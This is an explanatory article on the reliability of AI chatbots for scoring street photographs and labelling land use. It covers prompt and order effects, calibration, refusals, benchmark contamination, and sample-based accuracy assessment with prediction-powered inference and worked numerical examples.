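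On one street in Oakland, for example, nobody built or removed anything between June 2021 and January 2023, but by the second date the trees had lost their leaves and the sky was overcast. The model correctly reported no physical change, yet its scores for the two dates differed by 1.08 points on average, enough to make the street stand out on a map of change.

Scores for some qualities are much more repeatable than scores for others. Tan measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between places. It was 0.80 for greenery, 0.68 for beauty and 0.67 for wealth, but only 0.47 for liveliness and 0.40 for pavement condition. Trees and buildings stay in place, while liveliness depends on who is passing and a pavement looks different as light and rain change.

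### The order and wording of questions

Question order can affect the scores because the model generates each score from text that includes the previous ones. Always using the same order hides this effect but does not remove it, since a given order raises the scores of some photographs and lowers those of others.

The order of answer options can have a similar effect. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) tried all six orders of three labels in a test of whether a picture supports a sentence. Two of the orders gave similar accuracies, 44.5% and 41.3%, but the model often changed its answer for the same item. Reordering a list of land-use classes could likewise change many labels without much change in the overall score.

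Accuracy was similar for two of the orders, at 44.5% and 41.3%, but the model often changed its answer for the same item. With a list of land-use classes, many labels could likewise change while the overall score stayed stable.

Wording matters most when the question doesn't set a threshold. Tan showed Gemini 172 image pairs from four redeveloped positions and asked whether the street had physically changed. The dataset's annotators had marked a redevelopment in 14% of the pairs.

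| Prompt | Pairs reported as changed | Marked redevelopments found |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 98% | 24 of 24 |
| Also lists photographic differences to ignore | 86% | 23 of 24 |
| Also asks for substantial change only | 77% | 22 of 24 |

Even the strictest prompt produced far more reports of change than the annotators had labelled. Some of these reports described real changes that the annotators had not counted as redevelopment, such as a new construction fence and a kerb painted red. A reported rate of change therefore means little without the prompt's definition of change.

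Longer instructions do not necessarily have larger effects. In *GeoContext*, one sentence warning that the user's location hint might be wrong made models repeat the hint less often. It also raised accuracy by about four percentage points at sites where the models could usually locate the photograph without help, but made no measurable difference at the harder sites. The models filled in a checklist of visual evidence when instructed to, but this did not measurably improve accuracy at either kind of site.

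### New photographs and different cameras

Street View images requested through Google's interface can all have the same field of view. Volunteers' photographs come from many cameras, so a bench may appear in a wide picture but fall outside a narrow one. To isolate this effect, Tan rendered each of 40 panoramas twice, once with the narrow view of a dashcam and once with the wider view of an action camera, turned by 4°. Both pictures showed the same place at the same moment, so any reported change was false.

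Gemini reported a physical change in 23 of the 40 scenes, most often in street furniture or building facades. Tan then resampled both pictures to a common field of view, and the false reports fell to 2 of 40. This correction needs a reasonably accurate position and heading for each camera. It may work less well on volunteers' photographs, because real cameras also differ in lens, sensor and mounting height, which the experiment held constant.

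Correcting for weather and light is harder. Tan measured brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness and similar properties of the Street View images, but these explained almost none of the difference between two photographs of an unchanged street. In a separate test, three models tended to rate streets as worse-looking when the images had simulated fog, rain, blur or other defects. At realistic strengths, these defects changed the scores less than reordering the questions did. But the changes were mostly in the same direction, so a foggy day can lower the scores of a whole neighbourhood.

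### The model behind a name

Tan sent the same request for the same 400 images in both batches, and the scores differed by 0.58 points on average. That is more than twice the difference between scores from identical requests within the later batch. On six of the twelve qualities, the scores also shifted in one direction, by up to 0.32 points.

The cause is unclear. Tan reached Gemini through OpenRouter, which passes requests to several Google servers and returns no version number. Google may have changed the model, or a different server may have handled the requests. Within the later batch, answers to repeated requests differed by about as much with the same random seed as with different ones.

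This is a problem for anyone who scores new photographs each year and compares them with stored scores. Redevelopment changed the affected scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so a change in the service could be mistaken for a change in the city. Tan recommends scoring all the images in a comparison in one batch and reporting the prompt, access route and settings with the results.

### What averaging removes

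Averaging works on errors that vary independently from one answer to the next. Scoring each photograph with several question orders removes much of the instability in the scoring, including the response to invisible changes of compression. Tan's results imply that the variance of the difference between two photographs of an unchanged street is about

V = 0.71 + 0.75 ÷ *m*

where *m* is the number of question orders. One order gives 1.46 and four give 0.90. More orders bring the variance closer to 0.71, which comes from the photographs themselves. About half of the original variance therefore remains however often the model scores the same two images.

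Averaging over many streets reduces the part tied to the photographs, but only if the errors are independent. Street View cars photograph a city in campaigns, so neighbouring streets often share a season and sometimes a day's weather. If the changes at *n* locations each have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with one another, the standard error of their average is

SE = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

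With Tan's typical values of σ = 0.83 and ρ = 0.06, even this weak correlation soon dominates.

| Locations | Standard error if independent | Standard error with shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 140 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the standard error cannot fall below 0.20, a district photographed in one pair of campaigns would have to change by almost 0.6 points, about twice the largest effect of redevelopment that Tan found. The remedy is to compare the district with unchanged streets from the same campaigns and subtract their average change, which cancels the shared error.

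The same comparison also corrects for drift in the scores. Later photographs of unchanged streets scored up to 0.12 points higher, partly because the images had become sharper. Averaging does not remove this increase, but subtracting one group's change in score from the other's does, provided that both groups of streets span similar periods.

The scores remain unreliable for single locations. Tan ranked all the before-and-after comparisons by how much the scores changed on the four qualities that responded to redevelopment. Only one in five of the top tenth contained a marked redevelopment, and three-quarters of the redevelopments fell outside that group. The scores can help evaluate a programme that covers many streets, but they cannot show which individual streets improved.

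### Consistency on simple questions

Tan's scores are partly matters of opinion, but models are also inconsistent on questions with one right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting mugs or reading coloured letters on a sign. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would get all four variants in a family right on four attempts each.

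The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when all sixteen answers in a family had to be right. The table shows selected models, including leading ones from late 2026. Its last column covers only the families that test vision.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
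| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 29.2% |

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

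Repeating a request can expose unstable answers but not consistent mistakes. A second model may not expose them either, because different models tended to fail on the same variant of a question. In one set of four variants about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one but had little trouble with the other three.

Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounts, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

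These percentages do not apply directly to maps or street surveys, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and many of the pictures are computer-generated. But models also have trouble counting objects and judging positions in images of places, and even a small error rate can produce many errors in a survey of thousands of images.

### Refusals and forced answers

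A chatbot may also give no usable answer. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GPT-4V refused 21% of the tree counts and 15% of the vehicle counts, but only 5% of the landmark questions. They count answers in the wrong format as refusals, so a "refusal" may be a technical failure. Both versions of InstructBLIP "refused" every request to draw a box because neither followed the required format.

Leaving refusals out of the score can make a model look more accurate than it is. One version of InstructBLIP had the lowest relative error on trees, at 72%, but it gave no usable count for 54% of the images. If a model skips the hardest images, its error on the rest is a poor guide to how it would do on all of them.

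Refusals can also bias a survey. Suppose 79 of 100 forest plots have 40 trees each and the other 21 have 100 each, and the model declines to count the dense plots. The true average is 52.6 trees per plot, but the plots it counts average 40. Recording each refusal as zero would lower the average further, to 31.6.

Zhang and Wang told the model to answer "WITHOUT ANY refusal" when counting trees, because a general prompt had led to so many refusals that the results meant little. The 21% refusal rate is what remained after that instruction. Their prompt for disaster images also banned refusals but told the model not to give false information if it was unsure, and a model cannot always obey both instructions.

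In *GeoContext*, 43.6% of responses named no building when models could answer "unknown", but only 1.6% did when the prompt ruled that out. This drop did not mean that the models recognised more of the scenes. At sites where they usually failed to place the photograph unaided, their errors were typically as large as the distance from the site to the place in the user's hint, as they would be if the models had repeated the hint. *GeoContext* suggests that models fall back on the hint when they cannot recognise the scene and must name something, though the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

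Abstention, or declining to answer, is useful when it separates questions that can be answered using the image from those that can't. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) counts a question as unanswerable if the evidence is missing or contradictory, or if several answers are equally defensible. For example, asking what a building is used for would be unanswerable if its roof could equally belong to a warehouse or a supermarket. A good system has to decline the unclear cases and answer the clear ones correctly.

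A high abstention rate alone does not show that a model can recognise unanswerable questions. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, the best result of four models, but it also labelled almost all the answerable ones as unanswerable. A test therefore needs both kinds of question. In a land-use survey, it makes sense to offer "cannot tell from this image" as an option and to keep those answers separate from technical failures and blocks by the provider's safety filters. Such blocks were rare in *Humanity's First Exam*, where only Claude models triggered them, in at most 1.9% of attempts.

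### Measuring calibration

A model can answer and state its confidence instead of declining. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. To measure it, testers group answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here is an invented example with 100 land-use labels.

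| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 15 percentage points, or 0.15. Keeping only the labels with 95% confidence would raise accuracy from 72% to 75% but leave 40 images unlabelled. A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate against the share of answers kept.

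Low calibration error does not guarantee that users can identify a model's mistakes from its stated confidence. If 72% of a model's labels were correct and it stated 72% confidence for every label, it would have no calibration error, but a user could not tell the correct labels from the wrong ones.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a real example of constant confidence, measured by the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to its own words. On a set of general image questions, these probabilities averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right, giving a calibration error of 0.443. On another dataset the model was just as confident, but the error fell to 0.087 because the questions were easier and 91.1% of its answers were right.

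### Confidence on images of places

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on 1,455 ground-level photographs from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and text. Commercial models had calibration errors of 0.021 to 0.042 when identifying the continent, and errors were larger on more detailed questions. Open models reached about 0.11 on some questions, and overconfidence was most common on detailed questions about time.

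These calibration errors are surprisingly small. The commercial models identified the daylight phase, such as morning or sunset, correctly less than half the time, but their calibration errors on this task were only between 0.038 and 0.063. Calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the models' average confidence must have been about 50% or lower, which is unusual. Earlier work cited in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that most stated scores fall between 80 and 100, and WorldVQA found that models were severely overconfident when naming things in pictures. The difference may be partly due to how Wasi and colleagues obtained or grouped the confidence scores.

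*GeoContext* tested a more practical use of confidence. Models had to decide whether a street photograph was taken within 150 m of a named place, as a delivery company might do to check a driver's claim. The last column shows how often a model gave a confidence of at least 0.8 when it wrongly accepted a claim.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False acceptances with high confidence |
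|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100% |

Across the five models, 83.8% of false acceptances came with high confidence. A confidence cut-off at 0.8 would remove most of Claude Opus 5's false acceptances and almost none of Gemini's. Its usefulness depends on how many correct acceptances it would also discard. Claude Opus 5 also accepted claims much less often, and rejected more than half of the true ones. None of the models could reliably tell the right place from one 150 to 300 m away.

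### Where a confidence score comes from

A chatbot's stated confidence score is also generated text, and it may have little to do with the reasoning before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% for a version trained for better calibration. Such training can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy without making the score respond to the evidence for a particular answer.

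Verbal hedging is also hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude models hedged in 39% of the failed cases they examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. With a second AI judge, the rates were lower but the providers ranked in the same order. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may reflect a provider's style rather than a higher chance of error.

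A model's internal probabilities can hold information missing from its stated score, as the title of *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* suggests for two small open models. But they can also be useless, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's near-constant 0.999 shows, and many commercial services do not reveal them. Asking the question several times, with the options in different orders, is a rough substitute that works with any chatbot. If the answers differ, that is a good reason to look at the image. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, because it can make the same mistake every time.

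## Checking and correcting the labels before research or policy use

A city that has labelled 10,000 parcels of land with a chatbot does not know how many of the labels are wrong. The usual guidance on such maps comes from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their programmes. Its protocol, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), calls a map without an accuracy assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis" and advises against using it as a source of information. A model's own measure of its uncertainty does not count as an accuracy assessment, so neither does a chatbot's stated confidence.

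### Why a published score does not transfer

Map accuracy varies from place to place. Under the CEOS protocol, people who use a global map for one region should therefore check it again there, even if its makers have already checked it globally. A benchmark score is an even weaker guide to local accuracy than a global check, because it usually comes from different places, images and class lists.

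A model's labels for a class can be less reliable where that class is rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model finds 90% of industrial parcels and wrongly labels 10% of other parcels "industrial". On a test where half the images are industrial, 90% of its "industrial" labels will be right. In a city where 5% of parcels are industrial, it will produce 45 correct "industrial" labels and 95 wrong ones per 1,000 parcels, so only 32% will be right.

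Scores can also differ for the same model on the same test. On FIT-RSRC, a multiple-choice test about relations between objects in overhead images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 11.6% when the test's developers ran it and 35.3% when Ma and colleagues did. Most questions have four options, so the first score is well below what guessing would get, which suggests a problem with the prompt or with extracting the answers. Among the models Ma and colleagues ran themselves on a yes/no test, the remote-sensing chatbot Falcon scored highest, at 81.2%, but it scored 8.2% on FIT-RSRC. Its training relied on standard task templates, which a user's prompt may not resemble at all.

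### Tests that may have been in the training data

A test is contaminated if the model saw its images or answers during training. The score then partly measures memory, and accuracy on a user's own images is likely to be lower. Ma and colleagues audited the eleven tests in their survey for contamination. They rated the risk low if they found no overlap and the model came out before the test. They rated it medium if the model came out after the test or its developers disclosed too little about the training data, and high if the developers explicitly used the test, its images or its annotations.

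The rating depends on the model as well as the test, so most tests have a range.

| Test | Public since | Overlap with training data | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-multi | 2020 | uses images from AID, on which some models trained | medium to high |
| RSVQA-HR | 2020 | part of the training data of several remote-sensing chatbots | medium to high |
| FIT-RSRC | 2024 | one model has related training; several others came out after the test | medium to high |
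| XLRS-Bench | 2025 | some images come from public datasets; no sign that models saw the answers | medium |
| LHRS-Bench | 2024 | none found; the images were collected separately | low to medium |

Nine of the eleven tests are rated medium to high, and none is rated simply low. The overlap can be indirect. For example, training on AID exposes a model to the pictures in AID-multi but not to the extra labels.

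These ratings describe possible exposure, and the audit did not measure how much exposure raised any score. Users can avoid relying on those scores by testing the chatbot on the images they need labelled, which works best if the images are recent or unpublished. Public map labels are a less safe reference because the model may have learned them too.

### Preparing the labels

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) divides an accuracy assessment into three parts: choosing which places to check, deciding the right label for each, and calculating accuracy and area from the results. The paper covers maps of land change, but the same steps work for parcels labelled by a chatbot. The CEOS protocol recommends planning the assessment before making the map and reserving at least 30% of the project's budget for it. That share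 may need to be higher with a chatbot, since the labelling is cheap.

The first step is to define the classes, for example by deciding whether "industrial" includes warehouses, empty factories, or workshops with flats above them. The chatbot and the human reviewers should get the same written rules, or some of their disagreements will only reflect different definitions.

The next step is to settle the prompt and the model version. A user can try several prompts on a small set of parcels, but should leave those parcels out of the final check because the chosen prompt may suit them unusually well. A quick look at a trial map is also worthwhile. Olofsson and colleagues recommend it for catching obvious errors, or a map too poor to justify a full assessment.

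The chatbot should then label all the parcels in one batch, since its answers can drift over time. The project team should keep the raw replies and record the model version, prompt, settings, image dates and image sizes. If any of these change later, the new map needs its own check.

### Drawing the sample

The parcels to check have to form a probability sample. Olofsson and colleagues define this as a sample in which every parcel has a chance above zero of being chosen, and that chance is known for each parcel selected. Checking only the parcels that are easy to visit, or only those with a clear photograph, gives the others no chance of being chosen. Errors may be rarer on the checked parcels than elsewhere, and no formula can estimate the difference from the checked parcels alone.

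Drawing a separate random sample within each predicted class meets both conditions and ensures that rare classes get enough checks. If the chatbot reports new buildings on 100 of 10,000 parcels, a simple random sample of 500 will contain about five of those 100. A project can instead check all 100 and draw the other 400 from the remaining parcels. It can also sample low-confidence answers more heavily, as long as the calculation accounts for the different chances of selection.

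Refusals and unreadable replies should form a class of their own, with their own sample, because leaving them out can bias the results.

Some chosen parcels may be impossible to check because trees hide the building or nobody can get access. Replacing them with easier parcels would hide the problem. Olofsson and colleagues advise reporting how many parcels could not be checked. If these make up a large part of the area, it becomes a matter of judgement whether the remaining sample represents the whole.

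The number of checks depends on the precision required. If about 70% of the labels in a class are right, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 checks, and getting to within 3 points takes about 900. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the city.

### Labelling the sample

Reviewers need better evidence than the chatbot had, such as planning registers, street photographs or site visits. If they have only the same overhead image, they may make the same mistakes. A second chatbot may also repeat those mistakes, so it is a poor substitute for a reviewer.

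Reviewers should not see the chatbot's answer, because it can influence their judgment. Suppose reviewers working blind would reject 60 of 200 "industrial" labels, but would accept 20 of those 60 if they saw the chatbot's answer. The measured share of correct labels would then rise from 70% to 80% with no change to the map.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most for rare classes. In a city with 2,450 industrial parcels and 7,550 others, reviewers who label every parcel and mislabel 2% of each group will on average miss 49 industrial parcels and add 151 false ones. An estimate based on their labels will be about 100 parcels too high, and a larger sample will not reduce this bias. The CEOS protocol prioritizes the quality and independence of the reference labels over their number. Having two people label each parcel separately shows how often they disagree, and a third person can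 resolve the disputes.

### Correcting a total

In an invented example, the chatbot calls 3,000 of a city's 10,000 parcels industrial. Reviewers check 200 of these and 300 of the rest.

| Chatbot's label | Parcels | Checked | Industrial | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 3,000 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Something else | 7,000 | 300 | 15 | 285 |

The reviewers found that 70% of the "industrial" labels were right and that 5% of the other parcels were industrial after all. The corrected total is

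3,000 × 0.70 + 7,000 × 0.05 = 2,100 + 350 = 2,450

The chatbot's own count of 3,000 parcels was 22% too high because it wrongly included about 900 and missed only about 350. Because such errors may not cancel out, the CEOS protocol recommends estimating the area of each class from the reference sample and warns against just counting the map's pixels.

The corrected total has a margin of error because reviewers checked only 500 parcels. If *N* is the number of parcels with a given chatbot label, *n* the number checked and *p* the share of those that are industrial, then each label contributes *N*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* to the variance:

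- for "industrial", 3,000² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 = 9,450;
- for "something else", 7,000² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300 ≈ 7,758.

The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 131 parcels. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±257, or roughly 2,190 to 2,710, which is well below the chatbot's 3,000.

The same checks give the accuracy of the map, but only after scaling them up to the whole city.

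| Chatbot's label | Industrial | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Something else | 350 | 6,650 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,450 | 7,550 | 10,000 |

In the estimated confusion matrix for all 10,000 parcels, accuracy is 87.5%, precision for industry is 0.70, and recall for industry is 2,100 ÷ 2,450, or 0.86. Map specialists call precision "user's accuracy" and recall "producer's accuracy". Calculating recall directly from the 500 checks would give 140 ÷ 155, or 0.90, which is too high because parcels labelled industrial make up a larger share of the sample than of the city.

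Estimating hectares also requires the size of each parcel. Suppose the 3,000 "industrial" parcels cover 6,000 hectares, and the 140 that reviewers found to be correctly labeled make up 85% of the area they checked in that class, because real factories stand on large plots. The class then contains about 5,100 hectares of industry. Applying the 70% share of parcels would give only 4,200 hectares.

### Prediction-powered inference

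Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to averages and many other statistics. It starts from the average of the model's predictions for all the cases and adds the average error in a checked random sample:

estimate = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *f*ᵢ + (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

Here *f* is the model's prediction and *y* is the reviewers' answer. The first sum runs over all *N* cases and the second over the *n* checked ones. This form requires the checked cases to be a simple random sample of the whole set.

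To count industrial parcels, *f* and *y* are 1 for industrial and 0 for anything else. The average prediction is 0.30. Of all parcels, 9% are wrongly labeled industrial and 3.5% are industrial parcels the chatbot misses, so in a sample that matches these rates the average error is 0.035 − 0.09 = −0.055. Adding this to the average prediction gives an estimate of 0.245, or 2,450 parcels.

The method also works for numbers. Suppose a chatbot counts an average of 12 houses per image over 10,000 images, and reviewers find an average of 5 more per image in a random sample of 200. The corrected average is 17. If the errors have a standard deviation of 6 houses, the 95% interval is about ±0.8. Using the reviewers' counts alone would give about ±2.1 if the true counts have a standard deviation of 15. Including the chatbot's counts narrows the interval here because its errors vary less than the true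 counts do.

The correction makes no assumption about why the model is wrong. If the labels are poor, the errors vary a lot and the interval becomes wide. In the basic version, it can even become wider than the interval from the checked sample alone. A refined version prevents this, at least in large samples, by multiplying every prediction by a coefficient λ, which it estimates from the checks:

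estimate = λ × (average prediction for all cases) + average of (*y* − λ × *f*) in the checked sample

Setting λ = 0 ignores the predictions, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic formula. For a yes/no label, the best value of λ is the share of cases that are truly yes among the model's "yes" answers minus the share among its "no" answers. In the example, this is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

The table compares four ways of using 500 checks to estimate the number of industrial parcels.

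| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample, ignoring the chatbot | ±377 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±306 |
| Refined version, with λ = 0.65 | ±272 |
| Separate samples of 200 and 300 within the chatbot's classes | ±257 |

Without the chatbot, reviewers would have to check more than 1,000 parcels to reach a margin of error of ±257. With its labels, they can check over 500 fewer, even though nearly a third of the "industrial" labels are wrong.

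### Errors that vary with income or region

Researchers often use labels to study relationships, such as whether poorer districts contain more industry. Even highly accurate labels can bias such a study if the errors are related to income. In an invented example, the share of industrial parcels is the same everywhere, but the chatbot more often mistakes homes in poorer districts for workshops, perhaps because more of those homes have metal roofs.

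| | Poorer districts | Richer districts |
|---|---|---|
| True share of industrial parcels | 20% | 20% |
| Industrial parcels the chatbot finds | 95% | 95% |
| Other parcels it calls industrial | 10% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 97.4% |
| Share it labels industrial | 27% | 20.6% |

The labels are about 94% accurate overall, but they produce a false gap of 6.4 percentage points between the groups. With 10,000 parcels in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points, so a conventional test would find the gap highly significant. Labelling more parcels would shrink the standard error without correcting the gap.

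Errors that are unrelated to income lead researchers to underestimate real differences between districts, but they don't create false ones. Suppose the chatbot finds 95% of industrial parcels and wrongly flags 10% of the others in every district. If 30% of parcels are industrial in one district and 10% in another, the chatbot's labels will put the shares at 35.5% and 18.5%, shrinking the gap from 20 percentage points to 17.

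The correction has to let the error vary with income, because subtracting the same average error from every district would leave the false gap in place. For an ordinary linear regression, prediction-powered inference does this by regressing the chatbot's labels on income for all parcels, regressing the errors (*y* − *f*) on income in the checked sample, and adding the two income coefficients. From poorer to richer districts, the chatbot's average label falls by 6.4 points and the average error rises by 6.4 points, so the corrected difference is zero.

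The correction needs enough checked parcels at both ends of the income scale. With 250 in each group, the 95% interval for the corrected difference is about ±4 points, compared with ±7 using the checked parcels alone. If reviewers check only the richer districts, where good street photographs may be easier to find, they will see few false alarms and the false gap between the groups will remain.

When the chatbot's label is the explanatory variable instead, labelling errors can make the difference between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose air pollution is 10 units higher on industrial parcels than on others. Of the parcels the chatbot labels industrial, 70% are industrial, compared with 5% of the rest, so the measured difference will be (0.70 − 0.05) × 10 = 6.5 units. Dividing by 0.65 recovers the true difference, but only in a simple comparison where the labelling errors are unrelated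 to pollution. Large, smoky factories may be easier to recognise than small, clean ones, in which case the division gives the wrong answer.

### How companies and agencies use these tools

On 5 November 2026, the American satellite company Planet launched an application that answers questions about its images. Planet's *How Agentic AI Transforms Earth Observation Into Actionable Intelligence*, written while the application was in private beta, describes what users can ask. If a user asks for construction sites in Florida, the application searches the image archive and marks matching places on a map. Simple questions take seconds. A slower research mode follows a site over time, looks for signs such as cleared land or heavy equipment, and writes a report that includes the images. The application can also search for farmland that has become built-up.

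The launch version of Planet AI is free and lets users see the images behind each answer, according to IT之家's *Planet AI邀你“向地球提问”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Early testers mostly worked in conservation, land management and environmental compliance. Conservation teams could check a deforestation alert before sending out rangers, and compliance teams could identify industrial sites near waterways to inspect first.

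Planet's description of the tool gives no error rates. Users can reject false matches by checking the images, but those who need a total would also have to check a sample of unmarked places for missed matches.

The European Space Agency released a chatbot, Earth Virtual Expert, in October 2026. It answers questions about Earth observation from scientific papers and agency websites, and its developers adapted it using only text. If a user asks how vegetation in southern Europe has changed, for example, the answer comes from published research. The current release therefore provides no evidence about labelling land use from images. ESA (2026) plans to add the ability to search for and present satellite images in 2027.

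### Matching the checks to the use

Compliance teams are screening when they use the chatbot's labels to choose which sites to inspect first, then have inspectors determine what is there. In the invented city, inspectors who visited 1,000 parcels from the chatbot's "industrial" list would find about 700 industrial sites, compared with 245 if they chose parcels at random. Visits to mislabeled parcels would take up inspectors' time but let them correct those labels.

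Missed sites are the greater danger, because nobody visits them. The chatbot missed about 350 industrial parcels, or 14% of the total, and reviewers found this only by sampling the unflagged parcels. Even if reviewers checked 300 of the 7,000 unflagged parcels and found no industry, up to about 1% of the 7,000, or 70 parcels, could still be industrial at the 95% confidence level. The location of the missed sites also matters, because a region where the chatbot misses more of them will get fewer inspections.

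Published statistics need the full procedure, including the random sample, the correction and the interval. A correction for the whole city does not hold for each district. If the 200 checks of "industrial" labels were spread evenly over 20 districts, each district would have ten, and the estimate of its share of correct labels would be uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way. A city that wants figures by district has to check many more parcels or combine districts.

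Comparing years requires a new sample for each year, because the images, the model and the errors may all have changed. If the corrected total rose from 2,450 to 2,700 and each figure had an interval of ±257, the increase of 250 would have an interval of about ±363, so it could easily be due to chance.

Decisions about a single parcel, such as a fine, a tax rate or a refused permit, need evidence about that parcel. The correction shows that about 900 of the 3,000 "industrial" labels are wrong, but not which ones. Even if 99% of the labels were right, treating all 3,000 as proven would treat about 30 owners unfairly. A person should check each case using the register, recent photographs or a visit, and the owner should have a chance to respond.

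European farm payments are a model for checking labels, although the automated system involved is not a chatbot. Software uses satellite data to assess whether each parcel follows the rules. Planet supplies a tool for organising expert review of these automated decisions, and an app that lets farmers send geotagged photographs to the paying agency.

Planet also hopes that officials will one day ask its system to list building-permit violations by comparing satellite images with permit records. Such a list would include both real violations and false ones caused by misread images, missing records and permits filed under another address. Officials could use the list to decide which files to open first, but they would still need to check each owner's case individually.
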